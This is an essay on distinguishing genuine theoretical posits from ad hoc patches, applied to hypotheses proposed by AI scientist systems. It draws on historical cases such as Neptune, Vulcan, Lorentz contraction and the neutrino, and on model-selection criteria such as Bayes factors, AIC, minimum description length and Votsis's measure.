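# Telling genuine theoretical posits from ad hoc patches in AI-generated science

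## What makes a hypothesis ad hoc

An ad hoc hypothesis is an assumption someone adds to a theory to account for one awkward result. The Latin phrase means "for this". Scientists mostly use it as a criticism, and philosophers have argued for most of a century about what exactly the fault is. The argument matters because theories regularly explain measurements with posits, which are quantities, entities or mechanisms that are assumed to exist but were not directly measured. Examples include an unseen planet, an undetected particle and heat stored inside a wall. Some posits turn out to be discoveries, but others are ad hoc patches, supported only by the result that prompted someone to add them. A patch may still turn out to be true, but nobody has much reason to think so when it is added.

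Posits now also come from AI scientists, which are systems that propose hypotheses, test them on data or by experiment, and revise them with some autonomy. Suppose one has to predict a water tank's temperature from its heater's power and the room's temperature. The tank cools more slowly than any formula in those two quantities allows, so the program fits the data by adding a hidden variable that rises while the heater is on and falls afterwards. The variable may represent heat stored in the tank's thick wall, or it may only compensate for the drift of a bad thermometer. We can't tell which from the fit, because a program that is free to choose a hidden variable's values can use it to remove almost any discrepancy. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, quotes a similar remark by the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Black: "A nice adaptation of conditions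 will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena."

Philosophers developed their criteria for whether a hidden variable is real by studying cases from the history of physics. In these cases, a successful theory persistently disagreed with observations, and someone proposed an unobserved thing to remove the discrepancy.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus, then the outermost known planet, was straying from the path predicted using Newton's law of gravity. The prediction also depended on assumptions about how many other bodies pull on Uranus, how heavy they are and where they are. Philosophers call such extra premises auxiliary hypotheses. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that when a prediction relying on them fails, logic alone does not settle which premise to blame. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France suspected that the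 list of known planets was incomplete. Each assumed an unseen body beyond Uranus and calculated its position from the deviations. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, searched near the spot Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune within a degree of it.

Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, grants that the hypothesis was ad hoc in the plain sense, since Adams and Le Verrier introduced it to solve the problem of Uranus. But it also implied that there was a planet with roughly a certain mass and orbit. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, adds that it implied small disturbances in the orbits of other planets and in the Sun's own motion. Each of these consequences can be tested independently, that is, by something other than the result that prompted the hypothesis. Galle's observation showed that an unseen planet lay in the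 predicted direction, but the calculated orbit still had to be corrected. Le Verrier had put the planet at about 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the true figure is about 30.

In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter to explain an anomalous orbit, this time one or more bodies inside the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, advances faster than the pull of the known planets explains. The difference is about 43 seconds of arc per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, soon reported having seen one of the proposed bodies cross the face of the Sun. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and looked for it during eclipses for about half a century, but never confirmed a sighting. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the missing 43 seconds from general relativity, without an extra planet.

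Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, classes the hypotheses of Neptune and Vulcan as changes to a theory that do not seem ad hoc. It is hard to justify treating them differently, since the same astronomer proposed both planets using the same law and the same kind of evidence. Observers could look for both planets, and only by looking did they learn that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not. A criterion for ad hocness therefore cannot also serve as a criterion for truth.

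### Popper's rule and the shrinking ruler

Popper's rule is that a scientist may add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable, meaning that the system rules out more possible observations than before. In later work quoted by Votsis, he defined ad hoc explanations as those that are "not independently testable". On this view, science aims at theories with ever more testable content, and a patch that merely restores agreement with observations adds none. Popper also thought it somewhat circular to defend a hypothesis by citing the fact it explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) rejects that complaint. The fact is evidence for the hypothesis, but the reasoning is not circular because the hypothesis is offered to explain the fact, not as evidence for it.

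As a good auxiliary hypothesis Popper names Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, by which no two electrons in an atom share the same quantum state. The bad example is the Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction. Nineteenth-century physicists thought of light as a wave in a medium, the ether, through which the Earth moves. Albert Michelson, and later Michelson with Edward Morley, tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, and let mirrors return them to the start. If the apparatus moves through the ether at speed $v$ and light travels at speed $c$, the round trip along an arm of length $L$ that points in the direction of motion takes

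$$t_\parallel=\frac{L}{c-v}+\frac{L}{c+v}=\frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{1-v^2/c^2},$$

while the trip along an equal arm across the motion takes

$$t_\perp=\frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}.$$

The two times differ, so turning the apparatus should shift the pattern of light and dark fringes where the beams meet again. Michelson and Morley saw no shift of the expected size. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed that a body moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion by the factor $\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. This is exactly the amount of shrinking needed to make the two times equal when the shortened length is used in the formula for $t_\parallel$. Popper held that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences.

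In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed that it had one. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had published an experiment in 1932 with arms of unequal lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$. If the contraction is real and nothing else changes, the difference between the two round-trip times is

$$\Delta t=\frac{2(L_1-L_2)}{c\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}.$$

For equal arms this is zero at any speed. For unequal arms it depends on $v$, and $v$ changes as the Earth spins and circles the Sun, so the fringes should drift over the day and the year. Kennedy and Thorndike found no such drift. So the contraction by itself does have a consequence beyond the Michelson-Morley result, but a false one. Giovanelli (2017), in *Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction*, describes the fix Grünbaum identified, which is to add the assumption that moving clocks run slow. The frequency of the light then falls by the same factor, and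 the drift cancels. This "doubly-amended" ether theory accounts for all the optical experiments that support special relativity.

According to *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies*, a historical study of the episode, Popper accepted Grünbaum's point in a footnote but added that the contraction is still less testable than special relativity, and so may show that ad hocness comes in degrees. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, thought this missed the problem. Physicists around 1900 who called the contraction ad hoc meant that no independent evidence supported it, and Popper had turned this into the claim that no independent test was possible. Experimenters had tested FitzGerald's version within a few years, and Lakatos counts it as refuted.

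Laymon (1980), in *Independent Testability*, criticizes Grünbaum's reply, arguing that the two experiments are too similar for one to be an independent test beside the other. Laymon poses a dilemma, and on one horn of it, real experimental conditions prevent the Kennedy-Thorndike apparatus from testing even the ether theory without contraction. Whether or not Laymon is right, the dispute shows that independence comes in degrees. A test that closely resembles the original experiment is a weaker check than one of a quite different kind. Likewise, if a model is fitted to one batch of data, a second batch from the same machine is a weaker check than data from a quite different source.

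Lorentz's mature theory makes the same predictions as special relativity, so no experiment can decide between them. *Reassessing Lorentz's theory* prefers Einstein's account because it explains why all the laws governing matter and fields share the mathematical symmetry behind the contraction. Einstein traced the symmetry to a common cause, the structure of space and time, while in Lorentz's theory it is an accident that the laws share it.

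### The neutrino

Pauli, whose exclusion principle was Popper's model of a good hypothesis, also proposed one that looked much worse. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else leaves, conservation of energy requires every electron from a given kind of nucleus to carry practically the same energy, but experimenters found a whole range of energies, so some energy seemed to vanish. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy conservation fails inside the nucleus. In December 1930, Pauli suggested instead that a light, electrically neutral particle carries off the missing energy. He considered this a desperate remedy and doubted that anyone would ever detect the particle.

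The doubt was based on good physics. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated how often a neutrino would react with matter. They found that it could pass through far more solid material than the Earth contains, and concluded that there was no practical way to observe one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the neutrino alongside the contraction as an example of a posit that one could regard as papering over a deep problem in a theory.

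In 1956, 26 years after Pauli proposed the neutrino, Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines announced that they had detected it. They used a nuclear reactor, which emits so many neutrinos (antineutrinos, in today's terms) that a few react even in a modest tank of water. When one strikes a proton, it produces a positron and a neutron. The positron immediately meets an electron, and the pair turns into gamma rays. Some microseconds later, a cadmium nucleus in the water captures the neutron and gives off more gamma rays. Cowan and Reines looked for pairs of flashes separated by this delay, and compared the rate with the reactor running and shut down.

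Nobody in 1930 could have specified this test, because it depended on reactors, detectors and Enrico Fermi's later theory of beta decay. A hypothesis can therefore be testable even when nobody yet knows how to test it. This is in tension with Popper's advice to disregard a bare appeal to logical derivations that someone may discover in the future. The advice is sound as far as it goes, because anybody can promise a test, but Pauli offered something more definite. He proposed a particle with no charge, very little mass and, in each decay, exactly the energy that the electron lacked. Fermi used those properties in his theory to calculate the shape of the electrons' energy spectrum, which gave the hypothesis some independent support while nobody expected to detect a neutrino. Later researchers could not make a comparable calculation from a hidden variable with no fixed properties.

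### Zahar's three senses

Elie Zahar (1973) sorted out what people mean by the charge. Zahar worked with Lakatos's picture of science, in which a research programme has a hard core of principles that its members keep, a belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust, and a heuristic, meaning the guiding ideas about how to adjust them. As both Votsis and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy report the scheme, a theory is

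- ad hoc₁ if it has no novel consequences compared with its predecessor;
- ad hoc₂ if none of its novel consequences has been verified, whether because nobody has tested them or because they failed;
- ad hoc₃ if it comes from its predecessor by a change of auxiliary hypotheses that goes against the programme's guiding ideas.

This distinction helps clarify the four cases. The Neptune hypothesis was never ad hoc₁, and it was ad hoc₂ only until Galle found the planet. The Vulcan hypothesis was not ad hoc₁ either, but it always remained ad hoc₂. Popper charged that the contraction hypothesis was ad hoc₁, and Grünbaum answered that charge, while Lakatos thought the physicists of the day had been calling it ad hoc₂. The neutrino hypothesis was ad hoc₂ when Pauli proposed it and later stopped being so, although the hypothesis itself had not changed. Anyone who calls a hypothesis ad hoc₂ ought therefore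 to give a date.

The clearest example of an ad hoc₃ hypothesis is the proposal that phlogiston has negative weight. Phlogiston was a substance that burning bodies supposedly release, and some of its defenders made this proposal to explain why some substances gain weight when they burn. The main problem with the proposal is that it conflicted with everything else chemists believed about matter, though one can imagine ways to test it. Peter Lipton thought such cases explain why people distrust accommodation, the fitting of a theory to results already known. On his account, a theorist under pressure to fit a result will fudge, and is a poor judge of whether the fudge is coherent with the rest of the theory.

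The hardest sense of "ad hoc" to apply is the one that depends on a programme's guiding ideas, because someone has to say what those ideas are. Zahar used this scheme to argue that Einstein's programme had a stronger heuristic than Lorentz's. *Reassessing Lorentz's theory* objects that Lorentz had already used the same mathematical symmetry to derive results in 1895 and 1899.

### Novel when, and novel for whom

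Zahar's definitions depend heavily on the word "novel", which has more than one meaning. Popper and Lakatos meant temporal novelty, where a prediction is novel if nobody knew it to be true when the theorist built the theory. Neptune's existence was novel in this sense, but Mercury's 43 seconds were not novel for general relativity, because astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859. Yet most physicists counted the result as a triumph for Einstein, and it seems odd that its value as evidence should depend on whether astronomers happened to measure Mercury before or after 1915.

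That sort of case pushed philosophers towards use-novelty. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus 2013) recounts how writers from Zahar to Michael Gardner argued that what matters is whether the scientist used the evidence in constructing the theory, however old the evidence may be. Zahar's own wording was slightly different, since it concerned whether the fact belonged to the problem the theorist was trying to solve. A theorist can try to explain a fact without using it to set any part of the theory. For example, Votsis is convinced by John Earman and Clark Glymour's historical argument that Einstein aimed to explain Mercury's perihelion, but general relativity contains no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to produce the 43 arcseconds.

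John Worrall's later work explains why adjustable numbers matter so much, with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The wave theory of light leaves open the wavelength of any particular light. Shine a sodium lamp through two slits, measure the fringes, and calculate the wavelength from them. The theory with that wavelength now fits the fringes perfectly. But the fringes support this version of the theory only on condition that one already has reason to believe that light is a wave, since they went into fixing the number. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, the support is unconditional. The hidden variable in the water tank is in the position of the wavelength. Fitting its values to Monday's cooling curve shows what the stored heat must have been, *if* there is stored heat. Using those values to predict what happens when someone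 half-empties the tank on Tuesday tests whether there is any. (Statisticians also impose numerical penalties for added parameters, which address a related worry by calculation.)

Evidence can support a theory built to fit it. In a simple example from Deborah Mayo, someone averages a class's test scores and proposes that the class average is that number. The hypothesis comes straight from the data and could hardly be better supported. Under Mayo's standard of severity, passing a test supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis would probably have failed the test if it were false. The averaging case meets this standard because no further assumption is in doubt. A hidden variable usually fails it, since a flexible enough variable would have fitted the cooling curve even if no heat were stored anywhere.

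Patrick Maher's thought experiment suggests what prediction adds. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and says that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses beforehand, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone trusts the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is $(1/2)^{99}$, so that person very probably has a reliable method, whereas reciting known results is no evidence of one. Marc Lange then changed the example so that heads and tails strictly alternate. The person who watched is then about as believable as the one who predicted, because the pattern is plain in the data. On this account, successful prediction matters because it is evidence of a method that tracks how things are or of a hypothesis whose parts belong together.

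Jarrett Leplin objects that use-novelty makes evidence depend on what a theorist hoped and knew, which seems to have nothing to do with whether the theory is true. With an AI scientist, this history is at least easier to control than it was with Einstein, because developers can log the system's inputs and test it on data withheld from both the model and its builders. But if the system includes a language model trained on scientific literature, it may have learned the result in training, and then holding back a data file does not make the result use-novel.

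### Zeus and the law of free fall

Votsis wants rules exact enough for a machine to follow, and tests Popper's and Zahar's criteria against that standard. The hypothesis that Zeus exists, is sometimes angry, and lights up the sky with thunderbolts when he is explains lightning, but is about as ad hoc as a hypothesis can be. If we add the statement that objects near the Earth's surface fall with an acceleration of about 9.81 metres per second squared, the combined hypothesis has testable content well beyond lightning and passes the tests. By the letter of Popper's criterion it is no longer ad hoc, even though the addition does nothing to improve the Zeus hypothesis. Extra testable content is therefore at best a necessary condition for a hypothesis not to be ad hoc.

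The natural repair is to ask whether the extra prediction depends on the posit. Stones fall at the same rate with or without Zeus, so dropping them doesn't test whether he exists. This is a good working rule, but an argument of Scott's shows that it fails as a rule of pure logic. Consider the statement "either Zeus does not exist or objects fall at 9.81 m/s²". Anyone who believes the law of free fall has to accept it. The statement doesn't imply the law by itself, but it does when combined with the existence of Zeus. The prediction now depends on Zeus, so dropped stones appear to confirm that he exists. A person can see that the only reason to accept the either-or statement was the law of free fall itself, but a program that checks only logical implications would miss this.

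Votsis argues that evidence for one part of an ad hoc hypothesis does not support its other parts. If a hypothesis combines the claim that falling stones accelerate at 9.81 m/s² with the claim that Zeus exists, confirming the first does not change the probability of the second, because no part of either claim bears on any part of the other. The parts of the Neptune hypothesis do support each other. Uranus's deviations and the position of a faint dot in a Berlin telescope both depend on the same mass in the same place, so evidence for one raises the probability of the other. Votsis admits that the full version of this test is impracticable, because it requires objective probabilities that nobody has. Lange applies a similar idea to Lorentz's contraction hypothesis. He suggests that Einstein objected to it because evidence for the contraction did not support the rest of Lorentz's electrodynamics,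 and evidence for the rest did not support the contraction. That may be a little unfair to Lorentz. Giovanelli notes that Lorentz argued that the forces holding solid bodies together are electromagnetic and so change with motion, which would connect the contraction to the rest of his theory if he was right.

Popper's notion of "more content" also has a technical problem, which Worrall takes from Grünbaum. The obvious definition is that a new theory has more content if it has all the consequences of the old one and some others. But the accepted system implied that there were seven planets before Neptune was added, and that there were not seven afterwards. Each system has a consequence that contradicts the other, so by this definition even the Neptune hypothesis added no content. Worrall still thinks the idea behind the definition is worth saving, and for larger changes of theory he suggests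 comparing the new theory with close replacements for the old laws. For example, Newton's theory does not imply Galileo's law of free fall, because gravity weakens slightly with height, but it implies a law that no measurement from the top of a tower could distinguish from Galileo's.

Votsis raises two cases against Zahar. In the first, a new theory drops a superfluous posit, such as Zeus, and predicts nothing new. This is progress, yet the theory counts as ad hoc in Zahar's first sense. The same unfair verdict would apply if an AI scientist deleted a useless hidden variable from its model. In the second case, two scientists, F and G, start from a theory that explains only one observation, O₁, and independently arrive at the same successor, which explains both O₁ and O₂. G was trying to explain O₂ and F was not, so the successor has a novel consequence for F but not for G. The same theory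 is therefore both ad hoc and not ad hoc. Votsis concludes that a property that varies from person to person cannot indicate how well supported a theory is.

Worrall's later position seems to answer this second case. He asks whether a theorist *needed* O₂ to reach the theory, not whether a particular theorist used it. F reached the theory without O₂, so nobody needed it, and O₂ supports the theory regardless of which theorist proposes it. We can test a machine's posit in the same way, by rerunning the search without a given result and checking whether it still produces the posit.

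Scott's own definition depends on the alternatives to a hypothesis, not on prediction. Accepting a new hypothesis is ad hoc unless the core of the theory, the surviving auxiliary hypotheses and the troublesome evidence together imply it or make it objectively very probable. In the seventeenth century, Franciscus Linus, who held that nature contains no vacuum, explained the gap above the mercury in a glass tube by saying that an invisible material, the funiculus, filled it. Tiny holes in the glass, a gas that passes through glass, or vapour from the mercury would have explained it equally well. Linus's mistake was to accept one patch when the evidence left several open. The definition also suits the water tank, where stored heat and a drifting thermometer fit the same curve. However, it depends heavily on the core being right. With Newton's law in the core, Mercury's motion made a hidden mass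 seem almost inevitable, but the law itself had to be replaced.

### Variables that only summarise

These criteria all assume that whoever adds a variable is claiming that something exists, but people can add a variable without claiming that. The psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished the two cases in 1948 in *On a Distinction between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*. Their colleagues explained the behaviour of rats in mazes with "drive", "habit strength" and other quantities that nobody observed, and disagreed about whether these terms referred to anything inside the rat.

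MacCorquodale and Meehl use "intervening variable" for a concept that only groups terms from laws relating observable things. Electrical resistance is an example if it is defined as voltage divided by current. Its value is calculated from the measurements, and if the measured relation between voltage and current holds, statements about resistance are true without further evidence. A hypothetical construct has additional content, which they call surplus meaning. The electron is a hypothetical construct because its definition uses words such as "particle" and "charge" that do not reduce to meter readings, and every law about currents could hold even if electrons did not exist. Drive is an intervening variable if it is shorthand for a function of the hours since a rat last ate, but a hypothetical construct if it is the level of some substance in the blood, which a physiologist can look for.

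A summary can be useful, as Neal Miller (1959) showed with the example of thirst. Three things make a rat drink more: hours without water, dry food, and an injection of salt solution. Researchers can measure the effect by how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, and how much bitter quinine it will tolerate in the water. That makes nine separate relations between causes and effects. Introducing thirst as a single variable between them reduces the nine to six, three linking the causes to thirst and three linking thirst to the measures. This summary already makes the modest claim that a single quantity lies behind all three measures, which is wrong if the measures don't rise and fall together. But it doesn't specify where in the animal the quantity is or what it consists of.

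An intervening variable can't fairly be called an ad hoc patch if it is used only to summarize observations. MacCorquodale and Meehl complained that writers went further. A writer introduces "libido" as a name for certain observable tendencies, then some pages later describes it as flowing and being dammed up, as if the definition had established that a fluid exists. A report on the water tank could make the same mistake by showing that one slow variable, with a time constant of forty minutes, improves the forecast, and then concluding that the wall stores heat. Fresh forecasts are enough to check the first claim, but the second is about the wall and can be checked by putting a thermometer in it.

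## Formulas that penalise ad hoc hypotheses

Researchers can't test every hidden variable that a program proposes, so they have to choose which ones are worth testing. Fit is a poor guide, because adding an adjustable parameter to a model never worsens its best fit to the data. Statisticians have devised scores that penalise this extra freedom, chiefly the Bayes factor, the Akaike criterion and minimum description length. Votsis has proposed another score, which measures how far the parts of a hypothesis support each other. All four have exact formulas, so a program could in principle apply them without a person judging whether a hypothesis looks contrived.

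### Mercury and an adjustable rival

The Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the data. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, explain it with a friend who likes pranks and offers to toss a coin for a chore. If the coin has two heads, it lands heads with probability 1, and if it is fair, with probability 1/2. After five heads in a row the factor is $2^5=32$ in favour of the two-headed coin, although a fair coin can produce the same run. For data $D$ and hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$,

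$$B=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)},$$

and multiplying the odds one gave $H_1$ beforehand by $B$ gives the odds one should give it now. Someone who started out thinking a trick coin a hundred times less likely than a fair one should now think it about three times less likely.

If a hypothesis contains an adjustable number $\theta$, the probability of the data depends on $\theta$. The Bayesian takes an average over all its values, weighted by a prior, which is a distribution for how plausible each value was before the data came in:

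$$P(D\mid H)=\int P(D\mid\theta,H)\,p(\theta\mid H)\,d\theta.$$

The penalty comes from this average. A flexible hypothesis may fit the data very well at one value of $\theta$, but most other values fit badly and lower the average.

Jefferys and Berger apply this to Mercury's unexplained perihelion advance, using figures from a 1921 article against relativity by the astronomer Charles Lane Poor. Poor put the advance at 41.6 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty that Jefferys and Berger convert to a standard deviation of 2.0. He gave Einstein's prediction as 42.9, and nothing in general relativity can be adjusted to change it. The rival is Newton's theory with something adjustable added, such as a ring of matter, a slightly flattened Sun, or an exponent in the law of gravity that is not exactly 2. Jefferys and Berger give the rival's extra advance a normal prior centred on zero, because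 Newton's theory was well established and small departures from it were more believable than large ones. They set the prior's standard deviation at 50, because an effect as large as 100 would also have noticeably disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars.

The probability densities of the observed value are then

$$P(a\mid E)=\frac{1}{2.0\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(41.6-42.9)^2}{2\times 2.0^2}\right)\approx 0.16$$

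under Einstein's theory and

$$P(a\mid F)=\frac{1}{50.04\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{41.6^2}{2\times 50.04^2}\right)\approx 0.0056$$

under the fudged Newtonian one, where $50.04=\sqrt{50^2+2.0^2}$ combines the prior spread with the measurement error. The ratio is 28.6 in favour of Einstein. The rival does not lose because of its fit. With its free number set to exactly 41.6 it reaches a density of 0.20, slightly better than relativity's 0.16, but averaging over the prior cuts this by a factor of about 35. The textbook chapter *Bayesian model selection* calls such a reduction an Ockham factor. It is roughly the range of values that the hypothesis allowed beforehand, divided by the range that the data leave open.

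The 50 is the weakest of these inputs. Putting other spreads into the same formula gives:

| Prior spread of the rival (arcseconds per century) | Factor in favour of general relativity |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 17,000 |
| 20 | 69 |
| 42 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 28.6 |
| 500 | about 200 |
| 5,000 | about 2,000 |

The factor against the rival is high under a narrow prior, which makes an advance of 41.6 very surprising, and under a very wide one, which spreads the probability too thinly. Its minimum between these extremes is 27.76, so the evidence favours the other theory under any normal prior centred on zero. Jefferys and Berger show that the factor is at least about 15 for any prior that is symmetric about zero and falls away on both sides. The symmetry matters a little, because an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit could only advance the perihelion. All of its prior probability therefore belongs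 on the positive side, which lowers the factor from 28.6 to about 14.

This case is unusually favourable because relativity made a sharp prediction that turned out right. More often, the simpler theory predicts no effect and the data suggest a small one. Suppose that the water tank's cooling rate differs from the simple formula's prediction by three standard errors, and a program proposes a hidden variable that could push the rate either way. If the variable's prior spread is 10 times the standard error, the Bayes factor favours the variable by about 9 to 1. If the spread is 1,000 times the standard error, the same measurement favours the simple formula by about 11 to 1. Berger and Sellke (1987) call the choice of this scale "particularly troubling" in a similar calculation. Jefferys and Berger could at least appeal to the orbits of three other planets. A program that has just invented a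 variable has no comparable evidence, so its choice of spread can largely determine which hypothesis the Bayes factor favours.

### The Akaike criterion

The criterion that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973 needs no prior. It estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source, and for a model $M$ with $k$ adjustable numbers it is

$$\mathrm{AIC}(M)=-2\log L+2k,$$

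where $L$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data once those numbers have their best-fitting values. Lower scores are better. The $2k$ corrects for a bias that anyone introduces by fitting. Compared with the true value of an adjustable number, the best-fitting value raises the log-likelihood of the old data by half a unit on average, because it follows their noise, and lowers the log-likelihood of equally many new data by half a unit. The old data therefore overstate the model's success by one unit for each number, and the factor of 2 in front of the log-likelihood doubles this.

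In 1608 Galileo rolled a ball down a slope from various heights and measured how far it flew after leaving the slope. Jefferys and Berger fit his seven measurements with a quadratic, which has three adjustable numbers and comes close to the points, and with a sixth-degree polynomial, which has seven and passes exactly through them. If we know the size of the measurement errors, the sixth-degree polynomial gets the better Akaike score only when the quadratic's squared residuals, each divided by the error variance, add up to more than $2\times(7-3)=8$. When the quadratic is the true law, this sum averages 4, and the Akaike criterion wrongly picks the sixth-degree polynomial about 9 per cent of the time.

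Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this work to philosophers in 1994, as an explanation of why simpler and less ad hoc theories tend to predict better. They also noticed that someone could cheat by fitting a cubic, which has four adjustable numbers, and then presenting the best-fitting curve, say $y=5x^3+6x^2+2x+7$, as a model in its own right. This model has nothing left to adjust, so $k=0$, and it keeps the cubic's excellent fit without any penalty. Forster and Sober called this the sub-family problem. The same trick defeats the Bayes factor for Mercury. If someone reads the 41.6 off the data and presents it as what the fudged theory predicted all along, the Bayes factor favours the fudged theory over Einstein's by about 1.2 to 1.

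Forster and Sober replied that we can know an estimate is wrong even if the method that produced it is right on average. In their example, someone weighs an object on a kitchen scale, then tosses a coin and adds 10 kilograms to the reading for heads or subtracts 10 for tails. The results are right on average, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that this result is 10 kilograms too high. They argued that we likewise know the tailored curve's score is too good, because a small model that lies very close to the data tends to get an inflated score.

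Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, object that this reply would apply equally if a physical theory had implied the same cubic before anyone took the data. The curve would be just as simple and just as close to the points, yet its success would be impressive. They tested the difference on ten million artificial data sets of 100 points each. When they fitted a cubic to each set and scored it as having no adjustable parameters, the score overstated its predictive accuracy by an average of 4.0 units of log-likelihood, one for each coefficient, which accounted for its entire apparent advantage. They then took a single cubic, chosen in advance to be near the truth, and looked only at the data sets in which it happened to lie close to the best-fitting one. Its score was too high by only 0.43 on average. They conclude that such scores are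 reliable only if there was a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model.

A symbolic regression program, which automatically searches for a formula that fits data, may output a cooling law with the constants 0.37 and 40 already in it. If the program got those constants from the data, they count towards $k$, even if they look fixed in the formula. A good score, like a good forecast, does not show that the wall stores heat.

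The same reasoning suggests why prediction should matter. Data contain noise, so even a true theory does not fit them perfectly, and a theorist who has the data can build a false theory that fits them better, which statisticians call overfitting. A theorist who did not use the data cannot have overfitted them. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) therefore suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is a defective method only when the theorist fails to guard against overfitting. On their account, successful prediction is evidence of how the theorist built the theory, and it would add little if we already knew that the theorist had balanced fit against simplicity properly. This is encouraging for AI-generated science, because developers can write the guard into a program's code.

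### A patch as a list of exceptions

Minimum description length, a principle associated with Jorma Rissanen, treats a hypothesis as a means of shortening the record of the data. One writes out the hypothesis $H$ in some fixed code, then writes out whatever someone who knows $H$ would still need in order to reconstruct the data $D$, and counts the binary digits, or bits. The best hypothesis has the smallest total

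$$L(H)+L(D\mid H).$$

Votsis quotes Jude Shavlik and Thomas Dietterich, who wrote in a 1990 summary that "ad hoc hypotheses are simply lists of examples" and therefore save nothing.

Suppose the water tank's log has 1,000 readings, and the heater is on whenever the temperature is below 60 degrees, except at readings 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. Identifying one reading out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so listing the exceptions takes about 50. A patch that specifies that the heater is off at those five readings only moves the 50 bits from the second term to the first. The hypothesis that it is off at every 200th reading contains one number instead of five, and saves perhaps 30 bits even after counting the bits needed to encode "every". It also implies that reading 1,200 will be an exception, which gives it an independent test that the list lacks.

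A hidden variable can be a genuine posit or an ad hoc patch. If its value can be set separately for every reading, the variable is just a list as long as the data. But if two constants determine how quickly it rises while the heater is on and falls afterwards, it may replace hundreds of corrections with one line of code. The neutrino hypothesis began as a list of the energy missing from each decay, which Fermi later replaced with a calculated spectrum.

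However, lengths depend on the code. If the code has a short symbol for "the five readings at which the heater rested", the list becomes as short as the rule. Mathematicians have proved that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. That amount hardly matters with a lot of data, but with a few hundred readings it can exceed the difference in length between two hypotheses.

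Votsis also objects that the principle prefers the shortest hypothesis whatever the world is like. It can also penalise a hypothesis merely for its wording. A list that describes each observed swan in turn as white is much longer than "all observed swans are white", but the two have the same content if the list adds that no other swans were observed.

### Parts that support each other

Votsis's own measure is meant to depend on content and facts rather than wording. It measures how little a hypothesis's parts support one another, and he names it after Frankenstein's monster, which was stitched together from unrelated pieces. He calls two parts disjointed if every pair of relevant consequences, $\alpha$ of the first part and $\beta$ of the second, meets three conditions: $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have no true or partly true consequence in common; neither changes the probability of the other, so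 $P(\alpha\mid\beta)=P(\alpha)$; and they jointly imply no elementary fact that neither implies alone. The last condition deals with cases like two independent causes of one effect, where seeing the effect supports both.

The monstrousness of a hypothesis $\varphi$ is then the share of disjointed pairs among all pairs,

$$m(\varphi)=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i t_i},$$

where $i$ runs over all the ways of dividing the content of $\varphi$ between two propositions, $d_i$ is the number of disjointed pairs in that division, and $t_i$ is the number of pairs altogether. Summing over all the divisions means that nobody can improve a score by regrouping the same claims.

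The conjunction of Zeus and the law of free fall satisfied Popper's criterion but does badly on Votsis's measure. Suppose it has three parts: Zeus is sometimes angry, an angry Zeus lights up the sky, and falling objects accelerate at 9.81 metres per second squared. In a simplified count that takes each pair once, two of the three pairs are disjointed, because the law of free fall is unconnected with either claim about Zeus. Adding more true but unrelated physics would increase the number of disjointed pairs, whereas for Popper it would increase the content. Votsis expects much less disjointedness, perhaps none, in Newton's theory with Neptune added.

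The measure is less successful with Zeus alone. Votsis says that lightning confirms only the part of the hypothesis about lightning, not the existence of Zeus. But the two claims about Zeus jointly imply that the sky sometimes lights up, though neither does alone, so the third condition seems to class them as supporting each other. In the simplified count, the Zeus hypothesis without the law of free fall would then get a perfect score of zero. The measure detects the joining of unrelated claims, so it can miss a baseless patch whose parts are connected.

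Votsis admits that the measure cannot be used in practice because it needs objective probabilities. The counting would also be hard, since twenty elementary claims can be combined into about a million conjunctions, which make more than half a trillion pairs. Votsis also concedes that the measure ignores how strongly two parts support each other. As a workable substitute, he suggests checking only the logical relations, such as whether two parts are independent and whether they together imply something new. A program can do some of that, although logic alone would not show that two quantities rise and fall together.

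### A thousand useless patches

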